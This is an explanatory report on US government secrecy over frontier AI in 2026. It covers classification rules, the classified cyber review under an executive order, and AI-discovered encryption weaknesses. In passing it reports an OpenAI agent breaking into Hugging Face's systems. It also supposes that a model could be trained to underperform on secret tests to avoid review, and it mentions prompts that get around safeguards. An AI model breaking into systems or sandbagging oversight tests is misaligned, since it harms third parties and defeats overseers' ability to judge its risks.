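# Government Secrecy over Frontier AI Progress and the Atomic-Era Precedents

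## What classification is and what could be kept secret about AI

Government secrecy over frontier AI means that a government keeps knowledge about the most capable artificial intelligence systems from the public, by legal order or by private request. A few companies build these systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, so most of this knowledge originates in the private sector. In 2026 the US government began to keep some of it secret. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to set up a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of new models. Later that year the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects secret government systems, asked companies to pause some of their research. Some writers want the government to classify AI research methods as well,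 and cite the secrecy that US law has imposed on nuclear technology since 1946 as a precedent.

Classification is the formal kind of government secrecy. Officials decide that only people who have a security clearance and need a piece of information may see it, and anyone who discloses it faces penalties.

### How ordinary classification works

Presidents, rather than Congress, have written most of the American classification rules. The current ones are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in September 2026. That month, Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, urged Congress to take over writing the rules.

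Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have written authority to classify. The US government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include cryptology, scientific and technological matters related to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems related to national security. The official must also reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified. The expected harm determines the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

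The power to classify something for the first time belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads whom the president designates, and officials to whom they delegate it. Far more people make derivative classification decisions. Anyone who summarises a classified document, or follows an agency guide to what must stay secret on a subject, carries the marking over to the new document and needs no classification authority. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. A single line in a guide, covering for example the results of cyber tests on AI models, could lead to a great many documents being classified.

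To read classified material, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". The government grants clearances after a background investigation. A person has a need to know only if someone in the executive branch has determined that they require the particular information to perform or assist a lawful government function. A cleared engineer at an AI company who wants to see a government test result to make her own product safer does not obviously qualify. Agency heads can make exceptions in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to life. Officials normally set classification to lapse after ten years, or after as many as 25 if the material is sensitive enough, with special treatment for human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

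Government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees face reprimand, suspension without pay, dismissal or loss of access if they disclose classified information without permission, whether deliberately or through negligence. Prosecutors bring criminal charges under separate statutes, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917.

Officials who classify information improperly face the same administrative sanctions, at least on paper. The order bars them from using classification to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition, but it gives outsiders no right to enforce those limits in court. Harper describes overclassification as rampant under both parties. Nearly thirty years ago, the bipartisan Moynihan Commission recommended that Congress set the standard for classification in statute, and Congress largely ignored it. Congress did pass a narrower law, the Reducing Over-Classification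 Act of 2010, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* discusses alongside the order.

### Why a private discovery falls outside

For AI, the condition that matters most is government ownership or control. If a mathematician at the NSA finds a flaw in a widely used cipher, the finding can become Top Secret the same day, because the government produced it, cryptology is on the list of classifiable categories, and an official can readily describe the damage disclosure would do. If a researcher at an AI company finds the same flaw using the company's own model and money, disclosure might do exactly the same harm, but the government can't classify the finding because it doesn't own or control it.

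The boundary is not always firm. A company working under a government contract produces information for the government. A contractor or grantee who finds information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. When an agency tests a company's model itself, the results belong to the agency. Material that a company hands over voluntarily is harder to place, because the order does not define "control". The most natural reading is that the agency can classify its own copy and whatever its staff write about it, while the company remains free to do as it likes with the original.

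The order also bars officials from classifying basic research information "not clearly related to the national security". This protects much of academic machine learning, but probably not code-breaking mathematics. An official who believed that AI will decide the balance of power between states could try to argue that a better training algorithm is also clearly related to national security.

Congress can impose secrecy by statute without any of these limits, as it did in the Atomic Energy Act for the nuclear information called Restricted Data. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that this information is secret from the moment it is created, without any official's decision and whether or not the government owns it.

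AI research has no equivalent statute. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrain dangerous AI, concludes that agencies would need new legislation from Congress to run a classification scheme for AI research. A president can rewrite an executive order without Congress, but on this view that would not be enough.

### Company secrecy and informal requests

Ordinary classification mostly doesn't apply inside AI companies, so most secrecy in AI takes other forms. One is company secrecy, in which a firm withholds its methods for commercial or safety reasons and binds its staff through employment contracts. The firm can change its mind at any time. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*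 (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. Such a decision requires no government official or classification marking, and it gives the government no say over whom the company tells.

Informal requests, in which an official asks a company to hold back and the company agrees, sit between the two. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research because the NSA asked them to. One source said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's work nearly stopped in November. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios column, VandeHei (2026) was less sure that every company had complied. He also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased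 models without saying so publicly. He likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and approved of it as smart and proactive governance.

Physicists set a precedent for voluntary secrecy in 1940. Quist recounts that at an April meeting of the government's uranium committee, an admiral suggested that physicists impose whatever censorship on themselves they thought necessary, and said the government would do nothing. The physicists went on to set up prepublication review of papers on nuclear fission, more than a year before the United States entered World War II.

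Informal requests are fast, need no legislation, and can be dropped by a company and an agency as easily as they began. But they leave nothing to contest. A classified document identifies the official who classified it and gives a reason and an expiry date, and people with access to it can challenge its status before an appeals panel. A telephone call to a chief executive comes with no such record or appeal process. A company that sells to the government or fears regulation may also find such a request hard to refuse.

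The NSA is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold government clearances for sensitive cryptography work and to give the agency the first look at significant code-breaking results, according to the Reuters story in Geo News. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government often asks for clearances from private employees who do sensitive work on its behalf, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

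### Five kinds of AI information

Arguments about "AI secrets" often run together things that differ in who has them and in what a rival could do with them.

Model weights are the numbers that a company adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they own or rent, and outsiders use those models only through a paid service. Classifying the weights would therefore take little from the public at first. It would cut off company staff without security clearances and, if the rule also covered models whose weights are now published, the academics and small firms that study and build on them. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech probably does not protect weights but probably does protect the algorithms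 behind them.

Training methods include those algorithms, the recipes for data, and the engineering tricks that turn computing power into a capable model. Companies guard their best methods, but employees take the knowledge with them when they change jobs. Universities also invent many methods and publish them. Mark and Scher compare computer chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science, so methods would be the natural thing to classify under an atomic-style regime. University researchers, smaller companies and foreign scientists would then be unable to follow a field they helped to create. Outside safety researchers would have the same problem, and they often need to know how a company trained a model before they can explain why it misbehaves.

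Ordinary classification applies most easily to the results of dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Companies hold the results of their own tests, but the results of government tests meet the ownership condition from the start. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, runs some of these government tests.

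Even so, the government has so far reduced what the public learns from CAISI without any reported classification. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cites unnamed insiders who said the administration had told the unit to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By November, the unit had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, have not made up for the lost information. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents on the administration's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key papers, according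 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Customers, state regulators, foreign governments and most of Congress must therefore rely on what the companies choose to publish about their own products.

Discoveries made by models are results in some other field, such as a proof, a chemical process or a flaw in a cipher. Whoever ran the model has the result first, and that may be a company, a university or a paying customer. These discoveries are awkward to keep secret, partly because the people who found them may be foreign nationals without clearances. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and be unable to read it. Anyone with a comparable model may also find the same thing. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told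 Reuters. That is surely right over the long run, but a government may want secrecy only for the months it takes to replace the broken cipher. Secrecy would keep the flaw from independent cryptographers, who could check how serious it is, and from the people whose software depends on the cipher.

The last and least familiar kind of information is measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. A company can time its engineers with and without AI tools, or track what share of its experiments AI agents design and run. These figures help show progress toward AI-automated research, in which AI systems do much of the work of developing AI, including designing their own successors. Outsiders can run such trials on released models, but only the company can run them on unreleased ones, so company secrecy already covers the most important numbers. Unlike a training method, a measured speed-up would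 give a rival almost no help in building AI. The best reason to hide it is that it could alarm a rival government into stealing model weights or speeding up its own AI development. If it were hidden, though, legislators, allied governments and voters would lose a direct indication of how long they have to prepare.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Nobody can take back knowledge once it has spread, and even a modest delay can matter a great deal. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. The argument for delay is arguably stronger for AI, because a thief who copies a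 model's weights needs only computers to run them, not uranium or an enrichment plant. Delay also gives defenders time to repair a weakness before attackers learn of it.

Secrecy also excludes people who would have noticed a mistake. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, limited each worker to the information the job required. Quist writes that this rule significantly delayed progress at least once and allegedly nearly caused an accidental nuclear chain reaction at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. If AI progress were kept secret, a few officials and company executives would decide how much risk everyone else should run, based on evidence that no outsider could check. Some of them would have commercial or political reasons to find the risk acceptable.

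## The classified review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, traces the order to Anthropic's April announcement that its new model Mythos had breakthrough hacking abilities. Most of the order deals with conventional cyber defence, such as protecting federal networks, hiring security specialists and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3, which covers frontier models, is little more than a page long.

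### The text of the order

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for companies. Defense acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks.

The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations. Officials use them to set a threshold, and a model above it becomes a "covered frontier model". The White House text is loosely drafted, but on the most natural reading the NSA director sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

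The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days are counted back from the release to these partners, so the public could wait much longer, although news reports often describe the period as a review before public release. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

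Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Two standard clauses at the end of the order limit the disclaimer's effect. One preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, so an agency can restrict a model under one of those laws without contradicting the disclaimer. The other states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has wrongly designated its model cannot sue under the order.

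### What the order classifies

The order uses the word "classified" once, to describe the benchmarking process, which covers the test tasks, the scoring method, and presumably the scores. The same process produces the threshold. Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), reported that the threshold is classified too, although the grammar of the sentence leaves some doubt. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company is not entitled to learn how its own model scored.

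The order does not classify the voluntary framework, the list of covered models, the names of the trusted partners, or the length and outcome of a review, so the administration could publish most of this information without declassifying anything. The government's access to a model is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, but these are meant largely to protect the company's property and are not based on classification rules.

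### CAISI's reports and the June memorandum

Within days of the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing on leading models but to keep testing models internally. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo relayed. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

CAISI was weak by then. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed the unit's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft.

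The halt was narrower than early reports suggested. On July 17 CAISI released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the website of its parent institute, NIST (2026). That month CAISI and its British counterpart also tested another Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it well below the newest frontier models at hacking. NIST's publication list also includes a later entry on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and general guidance on evaluating AI and handling incidents, with one draft open for comment until February 2027. ABC News therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

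The list has no assessment of an American model from after the order. But the model evaluations it shows from CAISI's first year, before the order, were also of Chinese systems, all made by DeepSeek. The instruction seems to have prevented future public reports on American models more than it ended an established series of them. That is still a serious loss, because the American models are the most capable.

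Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted the administration's security concerns and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI's public work had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department in August to ask why officials had blocked the reports and removed two of CAISI's leaders.

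In September Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On its web page, NIST still gives the center the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that could threaten national security.

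On June 5, three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which is mainly about getting AI into use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. It also tells the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes this help as protection against foreign adversaries. Under the order and the memorandum, the security agencies buy from the AI companies, advise them on security and assess their models.

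### The Anthropic suspension and the release of GPT-5.6

On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. An export control requires a licence to share listed software or knowledge abroad or with foreign nationals. The Brennan Center (2026) described this one as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans as well, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

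Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal said on PBS that officials feared users could write prompts that got around Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. He said this was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public. The suspension lasted nineteen days. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that universities, health systems and banks discovered without warning that the government could cut off a supplier they depended on, with no published criteria or defined process for restoring access.

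OpenAI followed on June 26, when it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and shared their identities with the government. It said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress, which assembled this sequence, treats it as the moment when government approval became normal practice. By then, officials were already steering access to a new model through trusted partners, more than three weeks before the framework for doing so was due.

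### The framework that the White House kept to itself

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day it went through the document with selected companies. The White House would not publish the framework, as Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and uninvited companies did not learn what it contained. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document. They have since had to work largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

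The known details come from people briefed at those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, companies would have to limit which employees could use the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who opened it. A range of officials would take part, with no single office in charge.

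Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions. This spares officials from testing unfinished products, but it also means they may never examine a powerful model that a company uses only in-house.

Oddly, the exclusion of open models means that CAISI publishes its test results for Chinese open models, while the more capable American models go through a review whose rules are secret. This has some logic, since the government can delay the release of a closed model but cannot recall an open one. But a company deciding which model to buy can read an official assessment only of the Chinese product.

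The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents their models cause before release. The gap drew attention after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished, and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

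### The Super Intelligence Force and the December report

The intelligence agencies' role grew in the autumn. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the testing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose office oversees the NSA. A few days earlier AI executives had visited the White House and, according to Trump, signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

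The AI task force's members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff. It must report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). An intelligence chief leads the group, but it is not a purely secret body, since its announced duties include talking to consumer groups and religious organisations.

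In the December column that described rejected and withdrawn models, VandeHei attributed those decisions to "the administration" and did not name the NSA. He wrote that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and occasionally slows them. The claim deserves some caution because he gave no number beyond "several" and did not identify the companies, the models or any legal basis. If he is right, officials are doing something the order does not provide for. Section 3 allows the government to test a model and help choose who sees it early, but gives nobody the power to reject it. VandeHei said it was unclear why officials kept the arrangement quiet.

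### The reasons for secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A realistic hacking test may also contain flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them, escape designation and release a model that is just as dangerous.

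Secrecy also lets the NSA contribute what it has learned from decades of breaking into foreign systems and defending American ones. Much of that knowledge is classified, so a civilian agency that published its methods could not draw on it. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models.

Secrecy also benefits companies, because they hand over unreleased models. The Congressional Research Service warns that the government may ask probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that storing such details on federal systems could create a target for hackers.

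None of this explains why the framework itself should be secret. The only reason on record comes from an unnamed official, who told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A Semafor columnist suggested, more charitably, that the government has no real method to hide yet, and compared the moment to the early aeroplanes of the 1920s. Officials who expect to rewrite their rules every few months might prefer not to publish each version. But they were already asking companies to delay products, and a company can reasonably expect to keep a copy of the rules it is following.

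### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but she objects that outsiders cannot predict or check how officials use that power. She proposes judging the review by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

She first argues that a developer should be able to tell before a training run ends whether its model is covered, so the government should state the relevant capabilities and the standard of evidence in unclassified form. One person familiar with the framework told Axios that its definition amounts to the government saying "you know what I mean".

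De Mooy wants a fixed maximum length for reviews, after which the company may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. Twelve days passed between GPT-5.6's preview and the reported go-ahead, but no public rule set when the review period began or whether officials could extend it.

De Mooy also asks who gets early access and how the government chooses them. By August about 100 organisations had it, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Early access to a model that finds security flaws has commercial value and helps organisations protect themselves. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving it to one political party's national committee but not the other's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but no published rule would prevent or reveal it.

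Her fourth question is what a developer can do about a decision it thinks is wrong. She proposes a written explanation with narrow redactions, a defined way out of any restriction, and an appeal to a different authority, none of which the order offers.

Finally, she wants the public to get, at a minimum, yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, along with prompt notice of any restriction. She thinks the government should classify technical findings but disclose that a review took place. If VandeHei's report is accurate, officials have been withholding the decisions themselves.

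Other critics focus on who checks the NSA. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both writes the standard and applies it, so no qualified outsider can catch an error. It suggests that research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work for the government, assess models as third parties, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. That would add a second opinion without exposing the tests. But the centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the NSA, because they depend for money on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and not on the companies.

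### Published thresholds with secret tests

De Mooy's most practical proposal is to publish the threshold and classify only the tests. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures that triggered its rules, so that companies could work out their obligations, but classified its assessment methods.

For AI, the simplest published figure is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A company knows this number before training starts and can hardly dispute it, but it is a poor guide to hacking ability. A developer can stay just below the threshold, better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same computing power, and cheap additional training can add dangerous skills to a finished model. De Mooy would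 therefore use this figure only as a first screen, followed by tests of dangerous capabilities.

The alternative is to publish the capability that triggers review, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. The comparison with encryption is weaker here, because an engineer chooses a key length but nobody can determine a model's hacking skill from its specifications. If the tests stayed secret, a company would know what officials were looking for and when to call the NSA, but it could not confirm that they had scored its model correctly. Customers and legislators would know what kind of model the government thinks needs review. Publishing the capability would tell an adversary almost nothing, so the strong security case for classifying the tests does not extend to the threshold.

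### How far the arrangement is voluntary

Joining the framework is legally voluntary. A president cannot create a new duty to submit models by executive order alone, and developers face no penalty for staying out. The Congressional Research Service treats this as a possible weakness, because the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises companies on the order, notes that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become the expected standard, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure to join.

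The Center for American Progress goes further and calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, because the Anthropic suspension implicitly threatens every other company. The evidence that the government meant to punish Anthropic is thin. Officials cited a specific worry about Fable's safeguards, and the think tank concedes that the suspension may have been legitimate. However, the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Whatever the motive, the suspension showed OpenAI that the government could take a model off the market overnight, and OpenAI agreed to a limited launch two weeks later.

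The review is voluntary for the few companies at the frontier in the sense that they can choose whether to submit a model. But they probably can't release one over the government's objection without expecting an export control or some other reprisal. If several models really have been rejected in secret, the administration is running the kind of preclearance that the order disclaims. The word "voluntary" is accurate for smaller companies and the makers of open models, since the framework mostly leaves them out.

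## The cryptographic weaknesses that AI found in 2026

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government and kept the findings from the public for months. In December the companies confirmed the discovery in a statement, after discussing its contents and timing closely with officials.

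Most secure communication on the internet depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers with no earlier contact agree on a secret key. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. In its common form, RSA-2048, that product is 2,048 binary digits long.

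Nobody has built a large quantum computer, but one could solve such problems quickly, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. Governments and companies were moving to them before 2026. Two of the main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

### HAWK, an attack that Anthropic published

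Anthropic was much more open about a discovery it made in the summer. HAWK, a candidate for a US post-quantum standard for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. Such signatures show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. On July 28 Anthropic announced, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), that its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits removes far more than half the protection. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

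HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Publishing the weakness carried almost no risk because nobody had deployed HAWK. Keeping it secret could have done harm, since reviewers might have approved the scheme without knowing it was weak.

### Private reports and a pause in research

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI kept quiet were in systems already in use. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI in the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

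Outsiders had some warning in October, when OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results that it credited to an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that the release worried some leading cryptographers.

The NSA then asked Anthropic and OpenAI to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The request came weeks before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher.

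The companies seem to have paused at different times. Anthropic stopped in October, according to one of Reuters' two anonymous sources. In mid-November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. The Information first reported this instruction in *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Google's work also nearly stopped in November.

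These dates are uncertain because they come from anonymous sources and a leaked message. Anthropic sent new results on lattices to outside researchers on November 16, about a month after its reported pause. It may have finished that work earlier, or the NSA may have objected only to research on encryption now in use.

At first, OpenAI's pause looked like the company's own decision. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) described an internal rule that kept such work "need-to-know", and OpenAI declined to comment. Two days later, the Times linked the pause to the NSA. Until then, outsiders could not tell a government request from ordinary company secrecy.

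### The announcements of November 30 to December 5

On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. An unreleased version of its Claude model had found a new quantum method for tackling some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The method is nowhere near practical. *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough* (Shao, 2026) quotes Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a cryptographer at Cornell, as saying that it would need something "like a computer much larger than the observable universe". He still took the papers seriously because they contained algorithmic ideas new to cryptographers.

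Anthropic had let outsiders check this work. Several of the researchers who received it on November 16 later joined the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of 21 specialists who assess discoveries and advise on how to disclose weaknesses.

On December 2, the NSA warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of encryption that businesses and agencies currently use. It urged operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It also said adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected, though they welcomed it.

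Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption for organisations with sensitive data or complex systems, but advised most users to take a "measured approach" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, endorsed the NSA's call within a day.

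Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement on Saturday, December 5. The White House shared it on social media, along with a statement from Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the Saturday statements as a coordinated effort to calm the public after a week of alarming and seemingly contradictory warnings.

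### What the companies disclosed and withheld

The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), confirms that researchers at the two companies separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. A mathematical weakness affects every product that relies on the same assumption, unlike a flaw in one program, which an update can often fix.

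According to the statement, the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, have nothing to do with the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They also moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier.

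They did not name the affected algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said they had restricted access to the findings. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government explained whether the findings only weaken some mathematical assumptions or completely break a standard. According to Faisal, two anonymous sources told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048. That is reassuring about the best-known system, but no official has confirmed it.

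The statement discloses that the government helped decide what to publish, but it also does not mention that the government had asked the companies to pause their search for weaknesses. It describes testing models for cryptographic ability as something the companies do, although Reuters reported the next day that such work was largely at a standstill.

Most of the omissions have sound reasons. Naming the algorithm would show rival researchers where to look, and disclosing the method could save them months of work. Rivals could even compare the date of discovery with the release dates of known models to estimate how capable a system the work required. But without the dates, nobody outside the companies and the government can check how "promptly" the companies reported the weaknesses, or how long the government waited before warning the public.

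Outside review would have been possible without full publication. Anthropic gave specialists its lattice results two weeks before releasing them, and the same specialists could examine the unpublished findings under a confidentiality agreement. Nothing public indicates that independent cryptographers have done so. The public therefore has to trust the companies that made the discovery and a government whose code-breakers can make use of broken encryption.

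### The effect of conflicting messages

By Wednesday evening the public had heard three things that were hard to reconcile. Anthropic had cast some doubt on the mathematics of the new standards. The NSA was urging a faster move to those standards, citing a "significant threat". In a separate statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use.

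The messages are consistent if there were two discoveries. The published one concerned future encryption and was wholly impractical, while the secret one concerned some present encryption and was more serious, though not urgent for ordinary users. Few people could have worked this out in time. Even Otto's article for CyberScoop, a specialist publication, linked the NSA's warning to the lattice papers, which would have meant that the NSA was hurrying everyone towards the standards that had just come into question. The companies ruled out that link three days later.

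Experts summarised the week in different ways. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) presented the NSA's warning as a call to prepare for quantum computers, but that was only part of the warning.

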